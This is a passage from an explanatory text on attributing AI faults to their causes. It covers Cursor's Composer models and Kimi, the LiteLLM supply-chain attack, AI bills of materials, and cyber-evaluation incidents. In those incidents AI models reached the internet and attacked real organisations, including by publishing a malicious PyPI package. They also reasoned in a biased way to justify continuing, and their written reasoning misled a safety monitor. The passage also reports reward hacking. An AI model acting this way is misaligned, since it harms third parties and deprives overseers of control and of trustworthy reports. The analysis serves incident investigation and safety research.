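Even proof that Composer 2 descends from Kimi would not show that Kimi caused a particular fault. In the vLLM investigation, for example, Kimi K2 sometimes called tools that the request did not offer. The Indian Express reports that during the training of Composer 2.5, Cursor inserted a reminder of the available tools when the model made the same mistake. This similarity alone does not show that Composer 2.5 inherited the mistake from Kimi.

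Cursor's own training could instead explain the behaviour. Cursor varied the set of tools between practice environments and sometimes removed tools available in the finished product. A model that learned to rely on a tool in one environment might call it in another where it is missing. Many models with no connection to Kimi also make this mistake.

To separate the explanations, Cursor would need to measure the fault in Kimi K2.5 and in another base, before and after the same training, with the same harness and settings. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

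| Calls to unavailable tools per 1,000 | Before Cursor's training | After Cursor's training |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 12 |
| Another base | 2 | 3 |

The fault comes mainly from combining Kimi with the training, and Cursor could fix it by changing either one. Kimi made few such calls before the training, so testing it alone would suggest that the base was not the cause, but the training caused almost no trouble on the other base. The Shapley method from the loan case would assign 4.5 of the 10 extra calls to the choice of Kimi and 5.5 to the training. That split would hide the most useful finding, which is that nearly all the extra calls appear only when the two are combined.

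If both bases had gone from 2 to 12, the training would be the likely cause. If Kimi had started at 12 and stayed there while the other base stayed at 2, inheritance from Kimi would be a much more convincing explanation. In either case, Cursor would have to repeat the training with different random starting points, as in the Waterbirds study, because a single run can produce a habit by chance.

Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 already provide part of such a comparison, since both started from the same Kimi checkpoint. Cursor warned that the newer model was more prone to reward hacking, or earning the reward without properly doing the task. The shared base cannot explain that difference by itself. Cursor attributes it to using 25 times as many synthetic practice tasks, but it also changed its training environments and its method of giving feedback. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence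 that Cursor's training as a whole caused the difference than that the synthetic tasks did.

Retraining a trillion-parameter model on a second base to investigate one fault would be extremely expensive. Cursor could use a smaller model, as it did in the Qwen experiment, but the fault may not appear in one that small. It could also test the saved checkpoints of Composer 2 to see when the fault begins. If the fault suddenly became more common during reinforcement learning, that stage probably contributed to it, but a weakness in the base model might still have made the increase possible.

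An operator can give Kimi K2.5 the same tasks and tool list through an outside host, but then the harness differs as well as the weights. The benchmark scores show that changing the harness can matter almost as much as Cursor's training. Cursor could keep the harness the same by letting customers select unmodified Kimi K2.5 inside its tool, a setup it has already run for its own benchmarks.

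## The LiteLLM compromise and what an AI bill of materials shows

A business that uses Composer 2 at least knows that it bought something from Cursor. It also runs a lot of software that it never chose, because programs automatically install other programs they need. On 24 March 2026, one such program, LiteLLM, crashed a computer at FutureSearch, a company that sells AI research assistants. LiteLLM is an open-source library that connects applications to many companies' models. A plugin running inside Cursor had installed it, and the newest version contained hidden code that stole passwords and access keys.

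According to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), a mistake in the malicious code caused the crash that revealed the attack. One of the company's engineers traced the crash to the exact version of LiteLLM with help from Claude Code.

### From a security scanner to LiteLLM's users

Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the attack back five days, to 19 March, when attackers compromised Trivy, a free tool that checks software for security problems. LiteLLM ran Trivy in the automated process that tests and publishes its releases.

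*Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, names three weaknesses in that process. It did not require a specific version of Trivy, every step shared one environment, and that environment held long-lived publishing passwords. Dholakia and Jaff believe that the compromised scanner read those passwords. The attackers then uploaded two tampered versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, straight to PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install Python packages. Neither version had a matching release in LiteLLM's public source code.

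The published accounts disagree about how long the two versions stayed available.

| Account | Time until PyPI blocked the versions | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | over 119,000 |
| FutureSearch | 46 minutes | 46,996 |
| LiteLLM | about 40 minutes | not given |

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) deserves the most weight on the timing of the block, because PyPI imposed it. The report puts the first user report at 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, which is later than the blocking time FutureSearch gives. FutureSearch counted downloads for only 46 minutes, which would explain its lower total.

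LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) advises users to check installations made between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC, but the search scripts on the same page stop by default at 12:44. If PyPI's figure of 2 hours 32 minutes runs from the first upload at 10:39, the tampered versions were available until 13:11. An operator checking old records with the default setting could therefore miss installations from the last 27 minutes.

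Spam also made it harder to spread warnings. LWN, a news site for open-source developers, reports that bots posted hundreds of spam comments on LiteLLM's public problem reports, and at one point people were told to follow the discussion on Hacker News instead.

### Who had to check

Operators were at risk if they had installed LiteLLM that day without specifying a version, or had installed other software that installed it the same way. LiteLLM's hosted service and its official ready-made server package were safe, as were users who had stayed on an older version.

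PyPI estimates from download rates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations take whatever version is newest. LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installations a minute, and 119,000 downloads in 152 minutes is about 780 a minute, or 46% of the usual rate.

For many operators, the maintainers of another package decided which versions of LiteLLM could be installed. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* found 2,337 packages on PyPI that list LiteLLM as a dependency (a package they need in order to run). Of these, 2,054, or 88%, allowed the tampered versions. Most had set only a minimum, such as "version 1.80 or later", which the tampered 1.82.8 satisfies. Only a fresh installation during the attack could bring in the malicious code, so the 88% does not measure how many users installed it. But FutureSearch did not count packages that depend on LiteLLM through another package.

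Checking only the currently installed version could also miss a compromise. A server that installed 1.82.8 on 24 March and a clean version the next day would appear safe, although its passwords might already have been stolen. The operator had to search its logs from 24 March and, if it found a tampered version, replace every password and key on that machine.

The consequences could also reach companies that had never installed LiteLLM. Mercor, which supplies training data to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected, according to *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026). Unconfirmed reports suggested that the breach had exposed some customers' datasets. A customer whose data was exposed would have had to trace the loss through Mercor and LiteLLM to Trivy, although only Mercor was its supplier.

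FutureSearch could identify the faulty version by itself because the files were on its own computer, but it could not have traced the attack to Trivy, because that evidence was in LiteLLM's publishing system. LiteLLM's explanation of Trivy's role was still provisional when published, and LiteLLM had hired the security firm Mandiant to examine the evidence.

Operators can protect themselves with fairly little effort. A lock file records each package's exact version and its hash, a short string that is calculated from the package file and changes if anything in the file does. Operators whose lock files predated the attack were safe unless they updated them during it. PyPI also recommends a "cooldown", a setting that excludes any version less than, say, three days old. It would have kept out both tampered versions.

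A cooldown works only if somebody else finds the problem during the wait, though security researchers regularly scan new uploads to PyPI. It also delays urgent security fixes, so an operator needs a way to let those through.

### Four unchosen lines for each chosen one

The plugin's hidden dependency was not unusual. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026), Cesarano and Monperrus of KTH in Stockholm measured how much software of this kind a typical AI system contains. They assembled a representative stack of 48 open-source projects for collecting data, training and running models, and providing the infrastructure these tasks share.

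They started with a list of roles, such as storing models or searching documents, and used a language model to suggest projects for each role. They kept a project only if a primary source, such as an AI company's engineering blog, confirmed that somebody used it in production. They then chose a specific version of each project and ran the standard installation tools to find everything it would install.

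The 48 projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies. These have dependencies of their own, and following the whole chain leads to 11,508 packages. The projects contain 82.6 million lines of code. The packages add another 309 million that the operator did not choose, or 3.7 lines for each line in the chosen projects.

The count is too low in some respects, because the researchers included only direct dependencies for projects written in C and C++ and left out links that exist only while a program runs, such as those to graphics drivers. But few operators run all 48 projects. A company that rents a model over the internet doesn't need training software, and a program may never use most of the code in a package it installs. The ratio therefore measures how much code an operator has to trust, not how much of that code affects any particular answer.

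Trivy would not have appeared in such a count for LiteLLM. LiteLLM's publishing process used the scanner, but the library does not need it to run, so a user's installation tool would not list it.

Counting packages also leaves out companies. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) maps business relationships. The researchers started with 36 major model developers, searched the web month by month from November 2022, and used a language model to extract relationships from the pages they found. They identified about 9,700 organisations in over 13,000 documents and kept the 4,520 that appeared more than twice. Each relationship has a one-sentence description and a link to the source.

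An operator could use the map to look up who supplies its suppliers. Mercor appears in the study as an example of a data provider, so an operator that knew only its model developer might learn that a firm like Mercor supplies that developer. But the map leaves out private deals and is densest around the largest developers. It is also unlikely to show that a plugin installs LiteLLM, because companies don't announce free downloads in press releases.

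### What an AI bill of materials records

To know what is in its own system, an operator needs a list of parts, which neither study can provide. Manufacturers call such a list a bill of materials. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a program's components in a form that other programs can search. If somebody finds a fault in one component, every organisation with a good list can quickly check whether it has that component.

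In July 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from other countries published *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (CISA, 2026), which sets new minimum contents for SBOMs for ordinary software. According to the Australian agency's copy (ASD's ACSC, 2026), AI systems and cloud services may need more. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which includes CISA, had already published guidance in May on what to add for AI, with 50 fields in seven groups.

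| Group | Fields | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The list itself | 10 | Author, date, signature, tool that generated the list |
| System | 9 | Components, version, data flows, outside services |
| Models | 13 | Name, version, producer, hash, training methods |
| Datasets | 10 | Origin, hash, sensitivity, software used to create the data |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Software and hardware needed to run the system |
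| Security | 4 | Protective measures, certificates, known vulnerabilities |
| Performance | 2 | Security test results, uptime |

The model description should also cover lineage, meaning any earlier model the developer used to make this one. A complete entry for Composer 2 would have named Kimi K2.5. There is no separate field for a system prompt or sampling settings, although both can noticeably change a model's answers.

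The guidance is voluntary. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) suggests that following it could help companies meet some of their duties under the EU AI Act. In *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), the French agency ANSSI expects the guidance to change as the technology does.

The two dominant technical formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. In *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild*, Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues (2025) describe how a working group extended SPDX to cover AI. The group considered 103 possible fields and kept 36 for models and datasets, which became part of SPDX 3.0 in April 2024. According to the paper, organisations often prefer SPDX for licences and provenance (the record of where a component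 came from and who changed it), and CycloneDX for managing vulnerabilities. *AIBoMGen* (2026) reports that AI bills of materials are still not widely used, partly because good tools are scarce and the competing formats confuse developers.

### A sample entry

Suppose a travel insurer called Northway runs an assistant named ClaimHelp, which answers customers' questions about their policies. It rents a language model from an outside company and has its own searchable index of policy documents. A shortened entry might look like this. (Everything in it is invented except LiteLLM.)

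| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| List author and date | Northway Insurance, 20 March 2026 |
| System name and version | ClaimHelp 3.2 |
| Software component | LiteLLM 1.82.6, hash beginning 164a3ef3 |
| Language model | Orla Large, produced by Orla AI |
| Language model version | Unknown |
| Language model hash | Unknown |
| Search model | MapText 2, hash beginning 9c41 |
| Dataset | Policy index, created 4 January 2026 |
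| Software used to create the dataset | MapText 1 |

Northway has no access to the language model's file, so it marks the hash as unknown, as the G7 guidance instructs. The version is also unknown because Orla AI sells the model under a single name and does not say which version it is running. The list is formally acceptable despite both gaps.

### Would the list have helped?

Northway's list shows that ClaimHelp had a safe version of LiteLLM on 20 March. To find out whether ClaimHelp was still using a safe version four days later, Northway would need a new list for every installation, including indirect dependencies. It could then search those lists for the two tampered versions in seconds, rather than having to go through its logs.

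The list would not have detected the attack, because if Northway had installed 1.82.8 on 24 March, the new entry would have correctly recorded the tampered file's version and hash. Checking where the release came from is more useful. PyPI's Trusted Publishers system ties uploads to a project's normal publishing process and lets users notice a release that arrived some other way. LiteLLM adopted it after the attack.

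A list for ClaimHelp would also have missed a compromise like the one at FutureSearch, where LiteLLM arrived through a plugin in a programmer's editor. An editor is not part of the finished product, but it may run on a computer that holds the product's passwords, so Northway would need lists for its programmers' computers too.

**A silently updated model.** Suppose Orla AI replaces its model in April and keeps the name. Northway's list stays the same, with the hash still unknown. Such updates can greatly change a model's behaviour. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a study in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% over three months.

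The G7 fields include the model's version and the date of its last update, so the list would help if Orla AI filled them in and sent a new copy after each change. Otherwise Northway has to detect changes by repeating a saved set of questions. Even a perfect model entry would not have revealed Anthropic's faults of August 2025, because the servers changed while the model stayed the same.

**An index built with an older model.** ClaimHelp finds relevant policy passages with an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The index stores the numbers for every passage. When a customer asks a question, the system turns it into numbers too and looks for the passage with the closest numbers.

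In a much simplified case with two numbers per text, MapText 1 represents a passage on lost luggage as (1, 0), a passage on delays as (0, 1), and a question about a missing suitcase as (0.9, 0.1). The system scores each passage by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results, so the luggage passage scores 0.9 and the delays passage 0.1. MapText 2 arranges its numbers differently and represents the same question as (0.2, 0.8). Against the old index, the luggage passage now scores 0.2 and the delays passage 0.8, so the assistant reads the wrong passage and confidently explains the rules on delays.

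The system produces no error message, since 0.8 is a valid score. In Northway's list, the search model is MapText 2 and the software that created the dataset is MapText 1. But a person has to notice the mismatch, because the guidance doesn't require the two to match. The field for that software is meant for tools that label or filter data, so many operators would probably not think to enter an embedding model there.

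Northway can confirm this fault without any supplier's help by rebuilding the index with MapText 2, leaving everything else unchanged and repeating the question. Cesarano and Monperrus propose preventing such faults with a lock file for the whole AI system. The file would record which embedding model each index belongs with, so that a program could refuse a mismatch. They report that today's installation tools do not check this.

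They also describe a harder case, in which a document assistant gets worse over two weeks while its operator rebuilds the index, tightens a content filter and edits the system prompt. Component lists from before and after might show all three changes but not which one caused the decline. The researchers propose attaching the versions of every component to each answer, so that the operator can see whether the bad answers began with the change to the index, the filter or the prompt. They say mainstream serving software does not yet do this.

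### How complete the records are

An operator that uses open-weight models can generate an AI bill of materials from what the models' developers publish. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, did this for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models. They used OWASP's free generator, which also scores each bill of materials out of 100.

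The average score was 54.3, and the best was only 68.7. Even the average is flattering, as the breakdown shows.

| Category | Average points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Required format fields | 20.0 | 20 |
| Metadata | 8.0 | 20 |
| Name, version, licence and similar | 16.4 | 20 |
| Model documentation | 5.9 | 30 |
| Links to outside sources | 6.8 | 10 |

These add up to about 57 before penalties for missing fields. Every list got the first 20 points because the generator fills in those fields automatically. The documentation that would help someone explain a model's behaviour received less than a fifth of the points available for it.

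Only 39% of the lists named a dataset, and 17% gave technical limitations. Almost all had something in the description field, but just 211, or 0.22%, had a meaningful description instead of placeholder text. The lists named a dataset for 65% of models with a link to a research paper, compared with 35% of the others.

The generator may have caused some of the gaps. None of the 97,940 lists had an entry for intended use, which is hard to believe because that is a standard heading in the documentation developers write for their models. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction method may affect the results. The study is good evidence of what an operator would get by running this generator, but weaker evidence of what developers have written.

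Tools for ordinary software have gaps too. Reichmann, Krane and colleagues (2026), in *Poking Around in the Dark*, tested five popular bill-of-materials generators on programs in six languages. The tools were good at finding packages added by a standard installation tool, so they would probably have found LiteLLM. They almost entirely missed components added while a program was being built or running. One of the five was Trivy, so the program that writes the list can itself be compromised.

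The authorities define a component differently. Reichmann and colleagues point out that a service reached over the internet counts as a component under the US executive order on software security but not under the German agency's definition. Northway could therefore leave its language model off its list and still meet the German definition.

### What suppliers could disclose without giving away secrets

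Only Orla AI can fill in the unknown entries in Northway's list, and it may not want to. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, a supplier may be reluctant because its training data is under licences that forbid disclosure, because its training methods are trade secrets, or because anything it reveals could be used against it in a claim for damages.

Cesarano and Monperrus propose "negotiated versioning contracts" to deal with silent model updates. Under these contracts, a supplier would commit to an identifiable state of the model it serves. They do not draft the terms. The table shows what such a contract might contain if it also covered disclosure, starting with the terms that reveal least.

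| Term | Use to the operator | What the supplier gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Keep each dated version available for an agreed period | Can test whether an old version behaves differently | Almost nothing, but has to pay for running it |
| Give notice before changing the model, its settings or the servers | Knows when to repeat its tests | The timing of its changes |
| Attach a version label to every answer | Can sort good and bad answers by version | How many versions are in use |
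| Report a compromised component within a fixed time | Knows when to replace passwords | A security failure |
| Name the base model and the sources of training data | Can look for inherited faults | Possibly valuable choices |

The trade-secret objection to the first three terms is weak, because a date or a label does not help a competitor build the model. A supplier could reasonably object to the cost of keeping old versions, or to announcing every trivial repair to a server. The parties can address this by agreeing on how long to keep old versions and which changes to announce.

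Confidentiality is a much better argument against naming the training data, especially if the supplier has promised a third party not to disclose it. Cesarano and Monperrus suggest signed statements that answer a specific question and reveal nothing else. Their example is LAION-5B, a collection of five billion captioned images. In 2023, Stanford researchers found more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse in it and recommended withdrawing models trained on it where feasible, but no software linked the dataset to those models. To respond, an operator needed only a yes or no about this one dataset, not anyone's full list of training data.

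A signature shows who made a statement, but not that it is true. An outsider also can't check the statement by retraining the model, because two runs of the same training produce different weights. The contract would therefore need a penalty for false statements, or an independent auditor with access to information that the customer isn't allowed to see.

Suppliers understandably fear liability, but that is a poor reason for an operator to accept their silence, since the operator then bears the consequences of a fault it cannot trace. The two sides could compromise by agreeing that a prompt notice does not count as an admission of fault. A small insurer, however, may have to accept the supplier's standard terms. Cesarano and Monperrus expect some disclosures to ultimately require pressure from regulators or contracts. For now, the documentation duties in EU law mostly benefit providers.

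Contracts also don't help with free components such as LiteLLM. Northway has no agreement with the library's developers, so nobody owes it a warning. The G7 group says a list is not enough without tools that connect it to vulnerability scans and security warnings. Northway has to arrange this itself for the thousands of packages that come without a contract. It has to generate a new list at every installation and have a program compare all its lists, including old ones, with each new public warning.

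## Model tests that reached real systems, and the division of cause between model and test environment

Northway, the invented insurer, rented a model that it could not inspect. In a group of incidents that came to light in July 2026, the operators, Anthropic and OpenAI, had built their own models but bought some of their test environments from Irregular, a security company. They used these environments to test how well their new models could carry out cyberattacks. The models had internet access, although they were told in the prompts that they did not, and in a few runs they attacked the systems of real organisations.

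Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to find a piece of secret information (the "flag") on a fictional company's machines. Developers switch off the safeguards that normally block such work to measure the model's full ability, which is safe only if the test environment is sealed.

### Who found the incidents

An incident with a different cause prompted the search. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that during one of its internal evaluations, its models had escaped from a sealed environment through an unknown software flaw and reached Hugging Face's systems.

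Anthropic then began checking its own tests on 23 July, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It reviewed 141,006 runs and had found three incidents by the next day. They involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic told Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. Neither of the two organisations it managed to reach had noticed anything.

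Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI that it was affected too. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that a model had attacked one real website, but did not give the number of runs. Meta also disclosed a breach that occurred during an Irregular test, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem*.

Anthropic's first review missed a fourth incident, from January, because the AI agent used to find the relevant transcripts (the logs of what a model wrote and did) overlooked a set of them. Staff found these transcripts in August while preparing material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September, describes a much wider search that followed. A first pass over about 481 million transcripts picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet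 access. Claude reviewed those and found no other case as serious.

| Model | Runs | What it did | How it described the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a company with nearly the same name as the fictional one | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, which 15 outside systems installed, and reached a security company's database | Simulated |
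| Internal research model | 1 | Entered another organisation's system after its assigned target shut down | A replica, until it recognised a real company and stopped |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Entered another organisation's system after it had accidentally cut off its own target | Part of the exercise |

The UK AI Security Institute reported similar behaviour in August. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the test's scope in nine of 43 runs. The institute had switched on internet access deliberately, however, so those runs cannot help to explain the effect of an accidental connection.

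### Where the accounts differ

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published later in August, traces all the public disclosures to a single evaluation scenario, in which the fictional company's name turned out to match a real web domain. Anthropic counted a different scenario for each of its first three incidents, and only one involved a shared name. An open connection could have been a cause of all three, but a shared name cannot explain a package uploaded to PyPI. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that a shared root cause is not the same as a single incident.

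Irregular did not publish a total. It said only that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 "advanced simulations". This is consistent with Anthropic's figure, although the two companies counted different sets of runs.

The reason for the name clash is also unclear. Irregular blames human oversight, but adds that the domain was not widely known, and lists among its lessons that somebody can register a matching domain after a test is designed. Woodward pointed out that these are three different causes, and that Irregular's plan to recheck names continuously would address only the last. Comparing the date the domain was registered with the date the test was designed would show whether that last cause is possible.

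The companies also describe the instructions differently. Irregular says the instructions gave the internal addresses where the model would find its target. Anthropic says none of its prompts stated which systems were in scope. Both can be true, because a prompt can give a target's address without saying whether other systems are off limits.

Irregular and Anthropic disagree most about the models. Irregular argues that the case shows nothing notable about any particular model, because most leading models could have broken into such a poorly protected site. That is a reasonable point about ability, but it does not address whether a model should have tried. In July Anthropic largely agreed with Irregular, calling the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model. By September it had also identified two faults in its models, which were biased reasoning (interpreting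 evidence in whatever way allowed the task to continue) and recklessness (a willingness to cause harm to finish the task).

### Two necessary causes and an equal split

Saying that something caused an incident usually implies a claim about what would have happened if only that thing had been different. With two possible causes, each of which could have been different or the same, there are four cases, and only one of them happened.

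| | Model stops at signs that its surroundings are real | Model carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Environment sealed | No incident | No incident |
| Environment open to the internet | No incident | Incident |

If the table is right, both causes were necessary, because changing either one would have prevented the incident. Neither was sufficient by itself.

The Shapley method from the loan case can turn this table into shares. Let $E$ be the open environment, $M$ the model's disregard of the signs, and $v$ the number of incidents. Then $v$ is 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. Whichever cause joins second brings about the whole incident, and each joins second in one of the two possible orders, so

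$$\phi_E = \phi_M = \tfrac{1}{2}(0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The table stays the same if the two causes swap places, so the method must give them equal shares, and since the shares must add up to 1, each cause gets one half. This result needed no investigation, and it would be the same whether the open connection came from a typing mistake or from years of neglect.

The method would also assign half to each cause if either had been enough by itself, because the first cause added would produce the incident and the second would add nothing. But an engineer would then have to fix both faults, instead of either one.

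The shares also depend on how finely someone divides the causes. In the Opus 4.7 incident, the shared name may have been necessary too. Counting it separately gives three necessary causes with a third each. Two of these, the connection and the name, belong to the environment, so its share rises from a half to two-thirds, although the incident is the same. If the missing statement of scope was a fourth necessary cause, the environment's share drops back to a half.

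Responsibility depends on facts that the table leaves out, such as what each company knew and how easily it could have prevented the harm. Irregular supplied the environment and chose the name. Anthropic trained the model, wrote a prompt without limits and could have checked the connection before the tests began. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally ran automated reviews of only a sample of transcripts afterwards, and that outside tests were the biggest gap. Anthropic is therefore responsible for the model's share of the cause, as well as for its own part in the poor supervision of the environment.

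### Testing the sealed environment

Anthropic believes the incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. This is the more convincing of the two counterfactuals, since the models used a connection that was already open. To confirm it, an investigator would need the network settings from the day of each run and the record of outgoing traffic. The investigator could then close the connection, change nothing else, repeat the exercise many times and check whether any traffic left the environment.

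The repeat runs are worth doing because a seal can fail. In simulated coding tasks that no model could complete without crossing the boundary of its environment, Mythos 5 tried to cross it in about 60% of runs. Whether an attempt succeeds depends on how good the seal is, and OpenAI's models had found a way through theirs. The top right cell of the table should therefore read "no incident, if the seal holds".

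### Testing the model's part

The other counterfactual is harder to test because nobody can change only a model's attention to evidence. Anthropic mainly used resampling, in which researchers cut off a transcript at a chosen point, edited what the model had just seen, let it continue and counted how often it still took the harmful course.

The Mythos 5 continuations started when the model was about to commit to publishing the package. With stronger evidence that the internet was real, it acknowledged that possibility in 88% of continuations instead of about 11%. But it acted outside its test environment about 45% of the time with or without the stronger evidence. It stopped uploading the package by the original route only when told explicitly that the host was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload in 22% of continuations.

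These results support the table, with one qualification. Mythos 5 would probably have stopped if it had treated the internet as definitely real, but noticing that it might be real would not have been enough. An investigator who used the second condition as the counterfactual would get the opposite answer.

Other copies of the model, shown each piece of evidence by itself, judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly labelled about 1% that way. The model could recognise the signs, but something about the long run suppressed that ability. Similarly, a reminder of the exercise's scope stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing in the conversation, but 40% of the time when three of the model's own turns followed it.

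Opus 4.7 does not fit the table's labels because it openly wrote that its target was a real company. As one would expect, adding evidence that the company was real hardly changed its behaviour, but adding evidence about permission did.

| Added to the transcript | Continuations that acted on the real site |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| Record showing a long-established business | 67% |
| Notice on the site that access is not permitted | 23%, nearly all only reading |
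| Message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

For this model, the second cause should therefore be "did not check whether it had permission". If Anthropic had instead blamed the model's mistaken belief that it was in a simulation, it would have fixed the wrong problem.

The internal research model looked much better in July, when Anthropic noted that this model, its newest, had stopped by itself after recognising a real company. Replaying the same moment showed that this was partly luck, because the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of continuations. If that chance applied independently to every ten actions, the model would have about a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions. Anthropic does not know whether the chances are independent. If they are not, the model might have carried on indefinitely.

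Tests of the same model also pointed to another possible cause, the lack of a working way to end the task. When researchers gave the model a command for ending a broken task without penalty, it always gave up within four turns of finding that its target had gone. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to abort its task, failed because Anthropic's harness was misconfigured, and tried seven more times. A working command might have prevented that incident, even with the model unchanged and the internet still open. Replaying the run with one would be an easy way to test this, though Anthropic has studied this incident in less depth than the others.

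The two causes are also partly connected. The open connection made the prompt false, and a model told it has no internet access has some reason to think that whatever it finds is simulated. Anthropic now asks outside testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". Comparing the two wordings in otherwise identical runs would show how much of the model's error came from the set-up.

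### Swapping the model and tracing its training

The most direct way to fill in the bottom left cell is to put a different model into the same situation. When the transcript was continued from the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, Mythos 5 declined to proceed on the next turn in about 23% of continuations, Mythos 5.1 in about 85%, and the newer Opus 5 in all of them. This is fairly good evidence that the environment did not make the harm inevitable. But it covers only one turn, and the newer models were continuing a transcript that another model had written.

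Anthropic also built new exercises on a simulated internet and ran each model from the start. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These rates probably overstate how often this would happen in ordinary use, because the program running the exercise tried to provoke bad behaviour. The results are also confounded because, in every harmful run, the model described some part of the situation as fake, and this time it was right.

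The difference between models comes from their training. Anthropic had developed exercises that give a model an impossible task and reward it for accepting that the task can't be done. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few of these exercises and one without, and released the version without them, which its staff found more usable. It now considers leaving them out a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained with more of these exercises scored an average of 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, while the released model scored 4.1. Both came from the same checkpoint, which makes the comparison quite strong. Even so, Anthropic found no single root cause, and other models trained on similar tasks did not behave as badly.

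### Finding the responsible step in a log

Most operators cannot rerun a supplier's model from the middle of a transcript, but they have a log and can ask another model to identify from it which component caused the failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tests how well this works in systems where several AI agents share a task.

The researchers collected 184 failed attempts by 127 multi-agent systems to answer real-world questions. One system was Magentic-One, which was carefully designed and has agents for tasks such as browsing the web and reading files. The other 126 came from a program that assembles a team of agents for each question. Three experts labelled the agent and step responsible for each failure, which took them about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per case. They were unsure about 15–30% of their labels and settled those by discussion.

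The definition of a responsible step is a counterfactual. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if the run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let $\tau^{(i,t)}$ be the run after someone corrects agent $i$'s action at step $t$ and adjusts the later steps to match. The error is decisive when

$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0$$

When a run contains several decisive errors, the benchmark accepts only the earliest as the correct answer. This scoring convention would be a poor rule for assigning blame. Mythos 5 could have prevented the harm by stopping at any of many points before it published the package, but the rule would select only the first. The rule also cannot assign blame to a faulty environment, because every answer has to be an agent.

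The researchers tried three ways of having a model, mostly GPT-4o, find the error in a log. The model read the whole log at once, went through it step by step until it found an error, or repeatedly chose which half contained the error. The table averages the results over both types of system, with and without access to the right answer to the original question.

| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
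|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

Giving the model the whole log helped it identify the agent, but it then tended to misidentify the exact step. A combined method, which named the agent first and then checked only that agent's steps, raised step accuracy on Magentic-One from 7.9% to 12.3%. When answers within five steps of the correct one were accepted, the whole-log method reached 43.1% on the same system, which is accurate enough to show a person where to start reading.

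All three methods did better across many failures than on individual ones. Each correctly identified the Magentic-One agent that was most often at fault. An operator could reasonably use such a tool to decide which component to improve, but not to tell a customer which one had caused a particular mistake.

These scores date from May 2025 and probably understate what a current model could do, because later models are far better at long and complicated tasks. Researchers have also built more specialised tools, such as RAFFLES, which *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) cites. Long logs remain a concern, because step-level accuracy fell to almost zero on the longest logs tested, which had 93–130 steps. The Mythos 5 transcript has 1,881 actions, and the longest part of the Opus 4.7 incident has more than 2,000.

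The log also includes the model's own account of what it was doing, which can mislead a monitor, and stronger models do not solve this problem. Anthropic ran a monitor based on Opus 4.8 over the transcripts from 2026. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. Removing the reasoning doesn't always help, though, because the monitor caught the internal research model only because that model had written about the harm it was causing. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning would have caught both models.

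Anthropic's own investigators had the same trouble in July, when they read the transcripts, saw the models describe the internet as simulated and concluded that the models believed it. The company later said it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. The experiments on edited transcripts did much to change its view.

### The records investigators needed

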